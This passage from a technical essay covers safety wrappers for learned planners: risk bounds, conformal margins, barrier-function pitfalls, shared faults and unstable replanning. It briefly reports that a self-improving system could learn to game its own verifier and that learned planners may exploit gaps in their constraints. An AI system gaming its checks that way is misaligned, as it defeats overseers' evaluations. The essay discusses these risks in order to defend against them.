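Here Γ is the probability that the true state is outside its estimated range at some point in the period, and ε_t is the probability that the wrapper miscalculates the certified set in cycle t. If the wrapper calculates the set with a correct, deterministic procedure, every ε_t is zero and the bound is Γ + η. This is a reason to avoid testing actions with random simulations, which add risk in every cycle.

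A range must be wider to contain the true value at every reading in a day than at a single reading. If errors are normally distributed, a range with a 1% chance of missing the true value at one reading extends 2.6 standard deviations either way. To keep the total risk at 1% over 288 readings, it should extend about 4.1. The wider range leaves fewer certified actions, so the plant operates more cautiously. Better sensors allow a narrower range, so the wrapper can permit more actions without raising the risk.

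The range must also hold for all the measurements together. If 13 sensors each have a 95% range and independent errors, all 13 ranges contain the true values only 51% of the time. Raising this to 95% requires widening each range from 1.96 to about 2.89 standard deviations. Zhong and colleagues' robot could have the same problem if the stated sensor confidence applied to each patch of floor separately. A larger and more varied batch of paths would then be more likely to include one that crosses a patch the map wrongly marks as free.

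### When readings cannot settle the question

Sometimes the readings are the same whether or not an action is safe. Suppose the tank's sensor is stuck at 35, the last refill was 0, and the true level is either 30 or 40. A refill of 0 is admissible at 40 but not at 30. Since the readings are the same at both levels, the wrapper certifies a refill of 0 equally often at each. If it does so 1% of the time, it certifies an inadmissible refill 1% of the time at level 30 and blocks an admissible one 99% of the time at level 40.

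Wan and colleagues prove a general limit for two such states:

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

In this example,

- ᾱ is the probability that the certified set contains an inadmissible action when the level is 30;
- β is the probability that the wrapper leaves out the refill of 0 when the level is 40;
- δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two levels, from 0 if they never do to 1 if they always do. Formally, it is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any set of readings.

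The wrapper's decision depends only on its readings and any random numbers of its own, so the probability that it certifies a refill of 0 can differ between the two levels by at most δ. This probability is at most ᾱ at level 30, so it is at most ᾱ + δ at level 40. The probability at level 40 is 1 − β by definition, so 1 − β ≤ ᾱ + δ, which gives the inequality.

If the sensor is stuck 70% of the time and otherwise distinguishes the levels perfectly, δ is 0.3. A wrapper that keeps its risk at 1% must then block the harmless refill at least 69% of the time. This holds for any algorithm, because the proof does not depend on how the wrapper decides.

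Taking more readings helps if the errors are random. If the noise is normally distributed and two levels differ by a tenth of its standard deviation, δ is at most 0.05√T after T independent readings. A wrapper that accepts a 1% risk and blocks the harmless action 10% of the time needs a δ of at least 0.89, and therefore at least 317 readings. If the sensor is permanently stuck, δ stays at zero however many readings the wrapper takes.

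The plant can still operate safely. Engineers may rule out one of the states by other means. For example, after a certified refill of 0, the tank cannot be below 28, so the wrapper can discard any lower level without consulting the sensor. The wrapper can also choose an action that is admissible in both states, such as a refill of 3 or 4 at levels 30 and 40. If no such action exists, it can start the fallback. An operator may also accept a known risk, but this gives up the worst-case guarantee.

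### Margins from recorded errors

The separation theorem requires a range that holds for every planner. Engineers can get one from a firm limit on the sensor's error, as in the tank example. For people or traffic, there is usually no such limit, so many recent methods use conformal prediction to estimate a margin from recorded errors.

Suppose an engineer records 99 runs, notes the largest prediction error in each, and uses the 90th smallest of these errors as the margin around future predictions. If a new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that this error stays within the margin is therefore at least 90%.

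This 90% is an average over new runs and over the recorded runs used for calibration. It does not guarantee 90% in every kind of situation, so the failures could all occur on hot days. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger guarantee with two probabilities. With a probability of at least 95%, the recorded runs produce a margin that covers at least 90% of future runs. The other 5% allows for unrepresentative recordings. With 1,000 recorded runs, this means choosing the 939th smallest error instead of the ordinary method's 901st.

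Both statements fail if conditions change after calibration, and the planner can cause that change. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. Their predictor ignored this reaction, so when the car changed its plan, the pedestrian moved differently and the recorded errors no longer applied. Margins calibrated only once covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths, against a target of 90%. Recalibrating after each change also gave almost no coverage in the early rounds, because the newest recordings still came from the previous plan.

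Poor coverage does not always lead to collisions. In a second simulation, with six drones, all the methods avoided every collision. The other drones had learned to avoid each other, so they may have compensated for a poor margin.

To carry a margin over to a new plan, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance for how much the other agents could change their behavior in response. The drone test started with a margin of 8 meters, and the first recordings gave an error of 1.31 meters. Changing the margin by 1 meter was assumed to alter the other drones' paths by at most 0.6 meters. The next margin r therefore had to satisfy

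r ≥ 1.31 + 0.6 × (8 − r),

which gives r = 3.82 meters. Over later rounds, it shrank to about 1 meter while coverage stayed above 90%. The safety guarantee fails if the other drones react more strongly than assumed. The theorem that the margin converges requires a factor below one third, so the convergence in this test is only an experimental result.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar allowance. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) instead recalibrates repeatedly and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two and three agents, this raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods. But *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes about related work that proving recalibration converges does not guarantee coverage after every update.

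Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that when the wrapper blocks an action, the planner may propose different actions next, so error rates measured without the wrapper may not hold with it.

### Choosing among retrained planners

Retraining can cause the same selection problem as retries. Suppose an operator estimates the risk of 20 new planners from old records and installs the most ambitious one that looks safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this favors planners whose risk is underestimated. Ordinary conformal guarantees apply to a planner chosen in advance, so they no longer hold if the operator uses them to choose the planner.

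One solution caps how much more often the new planner may choose any action than a known safe planner does. If the safe planner breaks a safety limit in 0.1% of decisions and the new one chooses no action more than five times as often, the new one breaks that limit in at most 0.5% of decisions. This assumes both planners face the same situations and the environment responds to both in the same way. Conformal calibration then sets the cap to the highest ratio that keeps the average risk below the operator's tolerance.

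A practical drawback of the method is that the new planner can choose only actions that the safe planner sometimes chooses. Prinster and colleagues tested it on tasks such as designing molecules, where the risk is often a wasted experiment. Their guarantee limits the average loss, which may be too weak for a hard constraint on equipment. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) also warns that when each round's data shape the next planner, the observations depend on one another, and reweighting them individually does not fully account for this.

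### Adjusting the margin during operation

If conditions keep changing, the wrapper can adjust its margin after each error. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, do this for a filter that uses a neural network to score how safe each action is. After every cycle, the software updates its permitted error rate:

next rate = current rate + λ × (target rate − error),

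where λ sets the speed of adjustment and the error is 1 if the latest score was worse than the margin allowed for, and 0 otherwise. An error lowers the permitted rate, which widens the margin and makes the filter switch to its learned backup sooner.

The long-run share of errors is guaranteed to approach the target, but several errors can still occur in a row. With a target of 5% and λ = 0.1, 190 cycles without an error raise the permitted rate from 5% to 100%. The filter could then make up to 11 consecutive errors before the rate fell below zero and forced it to use the backup. In a plant with five-minute cycles, those errors would span almost an hour.

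These errors are also relative to the network's own scores, which may be wrong about the physical danger, and the backup has no safety proof. Huriot and colleagues describe the result as a soft guarantee. Their method had fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold in two simulated navigation tasks. It can therefore improve a learned filter, but it cannot replace a verified fallback. *When World Models Lie* (2026) also adapts a filter to prediction errors and reports better safety in simulation and on hardware, but offers no formal guarantee.

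### Filters that track uncertainty

A wrapper can also keep a belief, a probability for each possible state, and update it with every reading. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) represent the belief with many sampled states, called particles. Their filter chooses an action that keeps a required share of the particles within the limits until the next reading. They tested it on a robot that was not given its starting position and located itself by bumping into walls.

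If the filter allows a risk of δ between consecutive readings, the probability of staying safe over M such intervals is at least (1 − δ)^M. At a risk of 1% per interval, this guarantees only a 5.5% chance of getting through a day of 288 intervals without a violation. Guaranteeing a 99% chance of staying safe all day allows a risk of only about 0.0035% per interval, and conformal prediction needs more than 28,000 particles to certify a risk that small.

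The filter also has to find a permitted action every time, and a new reading must never move a belief from safe to unsafe. Vahs and colleagues did not see a reading do this in their tests, but one that shows the robot is somewhere unexpected could.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) certifies a belief-based filter for a car meeting a person who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Once the filter considers one possibility unlikely, it stops planning for the associated movements. The simulations used an adversarial person who had learned to move ambiguously, which kept the car uncertain about who it was facing. In 1,000 encounters, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%, compared with 77.7% and 37.6% when it used a filter that did not track beliefs.

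To certify the filter, Hu simulated 20,000 encounters of 10 seconds each. The car failed in 438, which certified a safety rate of at least 97.34%, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the certificate is wrong. Hu then trained a classifier to exclude starting states in which the car was likely to misjudge the person. Another 20,000 encounters from the remaining states produced 107 failures and a certified rate of 99.21%. The car had misjudged the person in 101 of these failures. In the roughly 5% of starting states that the classifier excluded, the car needs a more cautious filter or a human driver.

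The 99.21% rate applies to a single encounter, so over 100 independent encounters the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 55%. The certificate also covers only the simulated person's behavior, and it assumes that the filter's corrections do not change how encounters unfold. Because Hu ran the simulations with one task planner, an operator who replaced that planner would have to run them again.

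## What can go wrong while every guarantee holds?

The guarantees so far ensure that the equipment stays within the stated limits if the assumptions hold. A plant can meet every limit and still get no work done, or cause harm that none of the limits covers.

### Safe but stuck

*LiveSpec* (Khandelwal, Biswas and Sheth, 2026), presented at the automated planning conference ICAPS, demonstrated a wrapper whose constraints an operator can edit during a run, for example to close a warehouse corridor. The software turns the active constraints into a mask over the planner's options, usually in under a millisecond. If the planner reaches the same state three times, the conventional search algorithm A* takes over for the rest of the run, under the same mask.

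The system was tested on nine tasks, three each in a simulated warehouse, a block-stacking puzzle and the box-pushing game Sokoban. It solved the six that had no constraints or only required a detour, but not the three most restricted ones. In the most restricted warehouse task, it ran for 200 steps without completing the delivery. The learned planner chose the first two steps and A* chose the other 198. The mask excluded forbidden moves throughout, so a log of violations would be empty.

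It is unclear whether the delivery was possible. Khandelwal and colleagues call only the six solved tasks feasible, but they also report that A* alone solved both constrained warehouse tasks, which would include this one. If no permitted route exists, someone has to relax a constraint or change the goal. Otherwise, the fault lies in the planner, the search or the switch between them. On a small map, A* can settle the question by searching until it finds a route or runs out of reachable states. Larger problems may take too long to search, so a practical wrapper would limit the number of search steps and call an operator when the search reaches that limit.

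### Resting points short of the goal

A barrier-function filter can also stop a system that has a clear path to its goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) studies a controller that combines a barrier inequality with a progress condition. The progress condition requires V, a measure of distance to the goal, to keep decreasing. This condition is soft, so the controller relaxes it when it conflicts with the barrier inequality.

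In their example, a vehicle heads for the point (0, 0), and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centered at (0, 3). The distance function counts sideways distance more heavily than vertical distance:

V = 3x² + 0.5y².

A vehicle coming from above reaches the top of the obstacle at (0, 4.5), where V is about 10.1. To get around, it has to move sideways, but going either way first increases V, to about 10.5 after half a unit along the edge, so the vehicle stays where it is. In simulation, even a vehicle that started well away from the obstacle, at (4, 4), never reached the goal.

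If V weighted both directions equally, the same sideways move would lower it from 10.1 to 9.9. The top of the obstacle would still be a resting point, but an unstable one, so any small disturbance would free the vehicle. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that when the safe set has a hole, as it does around an obstacle, a single unstable resting point is the best one can expect. A different controller or barrier function can also shrink the region from which the system drifts into a stable resting point.

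Reis and colleagues add a constraint that rotates V around the goal as the vehicle nears the obstacle, so that the direction toward the goal never lines up with the direction into the obstacle. They prove that this leaves no resting points on the obstacle's edge, but the proof does not exclude resting points elsewhere. In their simulations, the vehicle reached the goal from every starting point. Mestres, Mousavi and Ames (2026) note in *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* that an earlier filter with a progress condition introduced other unwanted resting points. A planner that compares whole routes can help because it can accept a temporary increase in V.

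### When the filter keeps one limit and loses the rest

A filtered system can fail in worse ways than standing still. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) models a car whose filter limits sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it travels, to 2° on one side. The filter only adds corrective steering, and the car is stable at every speed without it.

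At 10 m/s, the filtered car always returns to straight driving. At 30 m/s and zero sideslip, it recovers only if it is turning at between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside this range, the filter keeps the sideslip within its limit by steering harder and harder, and the car turns faster and faster. The model has no steering limit, but a real car would reach one, and the sideslip guarantee would then fail too.

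This happens because holding the sideslip at its limit uses up the only control, leaving nothing to control the turning rate. Below 12.9 m/s, the turning rate settles. Above that speed it moves away from its resting value, and at 30 m/s the deviation doubles about every 16 milliseconds. Engineers can check for this in advance by holding the constrained quantity at its limit in a model and seeing whether everything else settles. Kiss and colleagues recommend an equivalent check before relying on a filter for recovery. For a stable system with two state variables and one such constraint, passing the check ensures recovery from every starting state. They also give an example with three variables that passes the check but ends up oscillating permanently. Systems with several constraints are harder still, and *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) notes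 that related work on such systems has addressed whether the constraints are compatible, but not whether the system settles.

### Wrong or missing constraints

A proof covers only the constraints that somebody wrote down. Under the tank's rules, surplus water spills harmlessly, but suppose it actually runs into a room with electrical equipment. With demand at 5, a fallback that holds the refill at 12 will spill 7 units per cycle once the tank is full, and the wrapper will report no violation.

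Adding an upper limit of 100 changes more than one line of the specification. After a refill of 12, the next refills can fall no faster than 8, 4 and 0, which raises the level by 12 units if customers draw nothing. The highest safe level after that refill is therefore 88. The old fallback also becomes unsafe, because it eventually overfills the tank.

A constraint can also be right for one phase of a task and wrong for the next. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter for a robot arm that picks up a can and places it in a bin. The filter has to let the gripper touch the can so the arm can pick it up. During placing, it also has to prevent the can from hitting anything. Without this second rule, the proof would still have held for the arm even if the can struck the bin.

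Software tests rarely find such omissions, so engineers look for them in other ways. Khandelwal and colleagues check their masks with unit tests, which can show that the software enforces a corridor closure but not that the operator closed the right corridor.

Hazard analysis starts before the plant runs. In a hazard and operability study, a standard method in the process industry, a team takes each quantity in turn and asks what would happen if there were none of it, if there were more or less than intended, or if it came too late. Asking about "more refill" raises the question of where the surplus goes. The team should include people who work in the plant, since they are more likely to know about the electrical room.

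Simulation can expose combinations that the team did not think of. Engineers run the planner behind the wrapper and record quantities that no constraint mentions, such as spilled water or valve movements. A learned planner is useful for this because it is trained to earn reward in any way the constraints allow, so it may exploit an omission that random proposals would miss. But a simulator includes only the effects that somebody modeled, so it cannot show a flood in an electrical room that it leaves out.

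Near misses in the plant can also reveal wrong assumptions. If demand reaches 13 when the tank is at level 60, the tank stays within its limits, but the assumed maximum of 10 is wrong, and the same demand near the lower limit could cause a breach. Operators should therefore review every reading outside its assumed range, even if no limit was broken. None of these methods can show that the list of constraints is complete, and a change to the equipment can make it incomplete again.

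### Faults shared by the planner and the wrapper

A wrong sensor reading can cause a wrapper to make the wrong decision even if its list of constraints is complete, and the danger grows when the planner uses the same reading. Suppose the tank's level is 27 after a refill of 0, but the sensor reads 38. The planner proposes 0 again because a level of 38 would be plenty, and the wrapper accepts, although the actual level can fall to 17.

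Wang and colleagues warn of such common-mode failures in systems that use shared representations and data to predict outcomes and to choose or score actions. They also note that a model's value as an evaluator depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates. A learned model may also drop information that matters only for safety. Two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in which action is safe. If the model compresses both into the same internal state, a wrapper that reads this state cannot tell them apart, however good its rules are.

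A common reliability calculation shows how much independence helps. Suppose the planner and the wrapper each miss an obstacle in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 0.01% of cases. If a tenth of each one's errors have a shared cause, the figure is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.11%,

which is about 11 times higher. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes. Improving the separate parts further would therefore achieve little, and it makes more sense to look for what they still have in common.

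A second sensor of the same type may not reduce this risk much, because the same dirt, power failure or calibration mistake can affect both. A flow meter is a better second source for the tank. The wrapper can use its readings to calculate the level by adding refills and subtracting demand. When the two estimates disagree, the wrapper can use the lower one, since only a low level is dangerous. If the tank also had an upper limit, neither estimate would always be the cautious choice, and the wrapper would need a third source or an action that is safe at both levels.

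The wrapper can predict outcomes with a physical model instead of the planner's learned one. Wang and colleagues point out that a physics simulator may have explicit validity conditions, whereas a learned simulator depends on how well its training data generalize. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) checks actions against a set of possible states. This helps less here, because a new fault in the shared camera could put the true state outside the set. The shield's size also grows exponentially with the number of categories the perception model can report. With 30 categories there are more than a billion possible sets, so it may be better to build the shield only for sets that occur in operation.

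Updates can also eliminate independence. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, points out that if a verification step judged changes to itself, it could learn to satisfy its own standard without improving. The survey therefore requires an external evaluator whose tests the improvement process cannot read, train on or change. The same precaution makes sense for a plant that retrains its planner automatically.

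### When the planner adapts to the filter

A planner trained without a filter may repeatedly propose an action beyond a limit, and the filter then corrects it each time. This can cause chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this on a simulated drone that had to follow a figure-eight extending slightly beyond the permitted area, so the planner and the filter were bound to conflict.

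Some planners were trained without the filter. Others were trained with it in place, started only from safe states, and received a penalty for each correction. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Rate of change of commands, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
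| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

Training with the filter gave higher scores and smoother flight as long as the filter stayed on. Without it, the planners with weak penalties could no longer do the task. A stronger penalty preserved the average score, although at a weight of 10 the results varied widely. All the planners broke constraints without the filter, so an unchanged score does not show that the filter is unnecessary.

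The faulty tank planner that always proposes a refill of 0 shows how this dependence can develop. The filter makes the smallest safe correction, so the refill settles at the steady demand of 5, and the planner earns a high reward for saving water without learning when to refill. If the filter is removed when the tank is at level 60, the tank drops below its limit in the ninth cycle.

Masks can prevent learning more directly. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes training in which a rule sometimes leaves only one permitted action. The training method adjusts the planner through the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. With one action left, that probability is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the planner learns nothing from that step. It may therefore get no useful practice in the states where the rule matters most.

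Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game with a filter in place. Two robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 meter field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained the filter against an opponent that tried to force such failures. They then froze the filter, trained the planners behind it in the simulator, and kept it for the matches.

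Planners trained and run with the filter won 76.5% of their simulated matches and avoided violations in 90.0%. The best planner trained and run without a filter won 56.0% and avoided violations in 84.2%. Adding the filter to that planner only for the matches raised its share of matches without violations to 87.6% but lowered its win rate to 51.3%. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter only for the matches cut the win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% and left the share without violations almost unchanged. Planners trained with the filter won 77.5% of those matches.

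Against a human opponent, the robot trained with the filter completed its task in 7 of 10 attacks and 7 of 10 defenses. The next best robot succeeded in 5 attacks and 6 defenses. These are small samples. The comparison robots also had no filter in the hardware tests, so the difference could come from using a filter during the tests rather than from training with one. Wu and colleagues did not test their planners with the filter removed.

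In theory, training behind a filter does not have to limit the planner. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a single learner can reach the best policy the constraints allow if the filter prevents every violation and blocks nothing else. Wu and colleagues prove a related result for two competing players. Their learned filter still allowed a violation in 10% of the simulated matches. It also uses the same observations as the planner, so a fault in those observations can affect both.

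An operator who trains a planner with a filter in place should therefore treat the filter as part of the planner. If the filter fails, the fallback should take over, because the planner alone may be unable to do even ordinary work. If engineers change the filter, they should retest the planner.

### Late answers and excessive caution

A wrapper can check an action correctly and still finish too late. The filter on Jung and colleagues' robot arm takes about 0.42 seconds per plan. While the arm carries out one part of a plan, the software predicts where the arm will be when that part ends and checks the next part from there. It accepts the next part only if the path is clear and the arm can stop safely afterward. Otherwise, the arm follows the last approved stopping maneuver. The prediction accounts for the arm's own movement during the calculation, but the check assumes that obstacles stay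 still. Someone walking at 1 m/s would move about 42 centimeters during the calculation.

The system needs a similar reserve for when the solver misses its deadline. The tank's stored refills of 7, 11 and 12 cover three missed deadlines, after which the wrapper can hold the refill at 12. Solvers often take longer when the system is close to several limits, so engineers should measure computing times in those conditions rather than rely on an average.

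Jung and colleagues also measured how a hard filter affects performance in simulated pick-and-place tasks. Without the filter, a planner trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 78% of runs but avoided every violation in only 58%, partly because it pushed clutter aside. With the filter, it succeeded in 68% of runs, all of them safe. The filter lowered the overall success rate but raised the rate of safe success. It also increased the average run from 723 steps to 1,385.

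Across 32 planner versions, adding the filter changed the rate of safe success by between −18 and +16 percentage points. Versions that replanned after 8 steps did better on average than those that replanned after 16, perhaps because shorter stretches are easier to certify. Operators should therefore compare candidate planners with the filter on, since it may change which one performs best.

Engineers can make a filter less cautious by reducing its margins, but this also weakens the guarantee. In tests on a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured model errors as large as 0.1267. Because there were many outliers, they set the filter's bound at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations. They also softened the constraints so the solver would always find an answer. Both choices helped the drone fly, but a proof that assumes errors of at most 0.0515 does not cover the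 larger errors they had measured.

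## Why does repeated replanning become unstable?

Every change of plan disrupts operations, even when the wrapper is right to approve it. Crews repeat their preparations, valves wear, and suppliers reschedule deliveries. Some revisions are worth this disruption, for example after a pump fails or demand jumps. Replanning is unstable when revisions cause more disruption than they are worth, or when each revision leads to another. In the first case, the revisions waste money at a fairly steady rate, while in the second they can grow until the equipment reaches its limits, even if nothing outside the plant has changed.

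### Four forms of instability

Howard's 2025 catalogue describes 14 kinds of unproductive behavior in a robot that crosses a grid of cells. Four of them apply easily to other operations.

In the catalogue's example of plan churn, the estimated costs of three cells near the start vary by about 1% at every step, so a robot that replans at every step keeps changing its first three moves for a negligible improvement.

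The robot can also alternate between two plans. Suppose two long corridors lead to the goal and their costs differ by about 1%. The robot enters one, turns back to enter the other, and never gets far down either.

In a loop without progress, the robot revisits the same few positions. Suppose it always moves to the neighboring cell with the lowest estimated danger. From cell A, the neighbors score 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so it moves to B, which scores 0.3. From B, the neighbors score 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so it moves back to A, which scores 0.1. The robot moves between A and B forever, even without noise, because it looks only one step ahead and ignores where it has just been.

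In paralysis, the planner keeps producing plans but the equipment never starts. If starting the equipment costs a little, waiting one more cycle can look slightly cheaper every time. Suppose that starting an efficient chiller costs 5 and saves 1 per cycle, but the planner looks only four cycles ahead. Within those four cycles, starting the chiller would save 4 and cost 5, so the planner waits. The calculation is the same in the next cycle, so the chiller never starts, although running it for a day of 96 cycles would save 91 after the starting cost.

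The catalogue has a single author and relies on illustrations in a grid world. Its only computed experiment is about a robot that learns to avoid places where it found poisoned food, which is not one of the four behaviors. The catalogue is therefore useful for naming the behaviors and explaining how they could arise, but it does not show how often they occur in real equipment.

Similar behavior can also come from too little revision. Howard recalls a drive in the Czech Republic on which the satellite navigation kept sending the car back to a closed motorway. The car went in loops because the planner never updated its map.

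### Near-ties and changing estimates

Suppose a grid can send power along either of two routes. The first costs 100.0 per cycle and the second costs 100.2, but the planner's estimate of each cost can be wrong by up to 0.5. In one cycle, it estimates 100.3 for the first and 99.9 for the second, so it picks the second. In the next, the true costs are unchanged, but it estimates 99.8 and 100.4 and switches to the first.

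If the errors are independent and equally likely to take any value in their range, the second route looks cheaper with probability

(1 − 0.2)² / 2 = 32%.

With new errors in every cycle, the chance that two consecutive choices differ is 2 × 0.32 × 0.68, or about 44%. A planner that runs every 15 minutes would switch routes about 41 times a day.

The wrong choice adds only 0.2 to the cost, so errors add an average of 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064 per cycle. Always using the worse route would add only 0.136 more per cycle. If each switch costs more than about 0.31, replanning has a higher total cost than never switching, even from the worse route.

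Repeated replanning becomes unstable because the planner's errors change between cycles. If the planner overestimated the first route by 0.3 in every cycle and had no other errors, it would always choose the second route, which would be slightly wasteful but stable. A model with larger but steadier errors can therefore produce a more stable plan than one that is more accurate on average.

Near-ties are more common when a planner compares more options. If 10 candidate plans have costs spread randomly between 100 and 200, the best two differ by about 9 on average. With 1,000 candidates, the average difference is about 0.1.

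An exact tie between options can cause the same problem without any sensor noise. Howard points out that the winner can depend on the order in which a search algorithm stores its options, or on a rounding error. For instance, most computers add 0.1 and 0.2 and get a number very slightly above 0.3.

A generative planner can change its plan even when its input hasn't changed, because it draws its output at random. If it produces plan A 60% of the time and plan B 40% of the time, two consecutive plans differ 48% of the time. With ten equally likely plans, they differ 90% of the time. Always taking the most likely output removes most of this randomness, but the next prompt will contain new readings and a new time, which can also change the plan.

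The weight a planner gives each goal can also drift. Suppose the planner minimizes energy + w × risk, where w is the weight on risk. One route has an energy use of 80 and a risk of 20, and the other has 95 and 4. At w = 0.9, the routes score 98.0 and 98.6, so the planner takes the riskier one. At w = 1.0, they score 100 and 99, so it takes the safer one. Howard describes robots whose weight on risk rises after a near miss and then decays. If the riskier route causes more near misses, such a robot can keep switching between the two. A near miss on the riskier route raises the weight and sends the robot to the safer route, where the weight decays until the riskier route scores lower again.

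### Nervousness in production planning

A small revision to a plan matters more when other plans depend on that plan. Factories encountered this problem long before learned planners, in material requirements planning (MRP). An MRP system starts with a schedule for finished products and works backward to decide when to make or order each part. *From MRP Nervousness to Shop Floor Schedule Nervousness*, by Rodriguez and Novas, describes how frequent changes to the product schedule spread into the requirements for parts. It traces the term "nervousness" to early work on MRP systems, including a 1975 article by D. C. Steele.

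For example, suppose a factory plans to build 50 pumps in each of weeks 3, 4 and 5. Each pump needs one motor, and 100 motors are in stock. The factory makes motors in batches of 100, which takes a week, and each motor needs two coils. It has only 100 coils, and its supplier delivers them in batches of 1,000, a week after the order. If a customer then asks for one more pump in week 4, the motors run out a week earlier, and the earlier orders change too:

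| | 50 pumps in week 4 | 51 pumps in week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| New motors needed | Week 5 | Week 4 |
| Start making 100 motors | Week 4 | Week 3 |
| Order 1,000 coils | Week 3 | Week 2 |

Adding one pump, a 2% increase in that week's output, brings forward the orders for 100 motors and 1,000 coils. If the customer cancels the next day, both orders move back. If the request arrives in week 3, the factory has already missed the date for ordering coils, so the planner has to revise the schedule again.

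Batches cause this jump because a change of one unit can determine whether the factory needs a whole batch sooner. If the factory had had a spare motor in stock, the extra pump would have changed nothing else.

Kazan, Nagi and Rump (2000), in *New lot-sizing formulations for less nervous production schedules*, list triggers that Steele and a later author identified, including changes to customer orders, forecasts and designs, supplier failures, scrap, and record errors. Some of these require a new plan. Correcting a stock record may also require one, but if someone enters the wrong number and corrects it an hour later, the factory may change its orders twice unnecessarily.

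### A planning horizon that keeps moving

New forecasts for later weeks can change the first order in a plan, even when the existing forecasts stay the same. Suppose each order costs 100 to place, and storing one unit for a week costs 1. Demand is 40, 60, 50, 60 and 50 in weeks 1 to 5. The planner starts with forecasts for weeks 1 and 2, then receives the other three one at a time before the first order is due.

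| Forecast covers | Cheapest weeks to order | First order | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1 | 100 | 160 |
| 3 weeks | 1, 2 | 40 | 250 |
| 4 weeks | 1, 3 | 100 | 320 |
| 5 weeks | 1, 2, 4 | 40 | 400 |

With two weeks of forecasts, the cheapest plan is to order all 100 units at once. Once the forecast for week 3 is added, the cheapest plan is to order only 40 units at first and combine weeks 2 and 3. Adding week 4 makes it cheaper to combine weeks 1 and 2 again, and weeks 3 and 4, so the first order returns to 100. The first order keeps switching between 100 and 40 units even though the planner finds the cheapest plan every time and every forecast is correct.

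Federgruen and Tzur, in *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure*, call this the truncated horizon effect. They distinguish it from the revised data effect, in which new information changes forecasts or costs already in the plan. They also show how to find a forecast long enough that no later information can change the first orders. In their numerical study, a forecast covering a few orders was usually enough, particularly when demand or costs varied a lot, so the effect may be uncommon with a reasonably long forecast. However, their model has no capacity limits, and they note that no exact procedure of this kind was known for models with them.

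Simpler planning rules that ignore later demand still have to revise their orders when forecasts change. Federgruen and Tzur therefore also reject the common claim that these rules are less nervous than exact optimization.

A revision is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs to change the plan. Kazan and colleagues count three kinds of change: new production runs, canceled runs and altered quantities. In the example, when the third week appears, keeping the first order at 100 would bring the total cost to 260, so changing it to 40 saves 10. Suppose an extra order at short notice costs 8 and each unit added to or removed from an existing order costs 0.1. The revision removes 60 units from the first order and adds an order in week 2, so the changes cost 6 + 8 = 14, for a net loss of 4. An optimizer that leaves out these costs will still recommend the revision.

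### Delayed effects

A planner can also overreact if its actions take time to show results. Suppose a warehouse sells 100 units per cycle and its stock is 20 units below target. Orders take three cycles to arrive. Each cycle, the planner orders 100 units plus the current shortfall, but ignores extra units already on their way.

In cycle 1, the planner orders 120 units. In cycles 2 and 3, the stock is still 20 below target, so it orders 120 again each time. The extra 20 units from the first order close the gap in cycle 4, but the extra units from the next two orders still arrive, and by cycle 6 the stock is 40 above target. The planner then cuts its orders, again for too long, and the stock is 80 below target in cycle 11. Although sales stay at 100 throughout, each correction creates a larger error than the one it was meant to fix.

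A planner that counted the units on their way would order 120 once and then return to 100. Cooling plants can have the same problem, since a change in water temperature may take several cycles to reach the rooms. If the planner's model leaves out this delay, replanning more often gives the planner more chances to repeat a correction before the first one takes effect.

### Several planners

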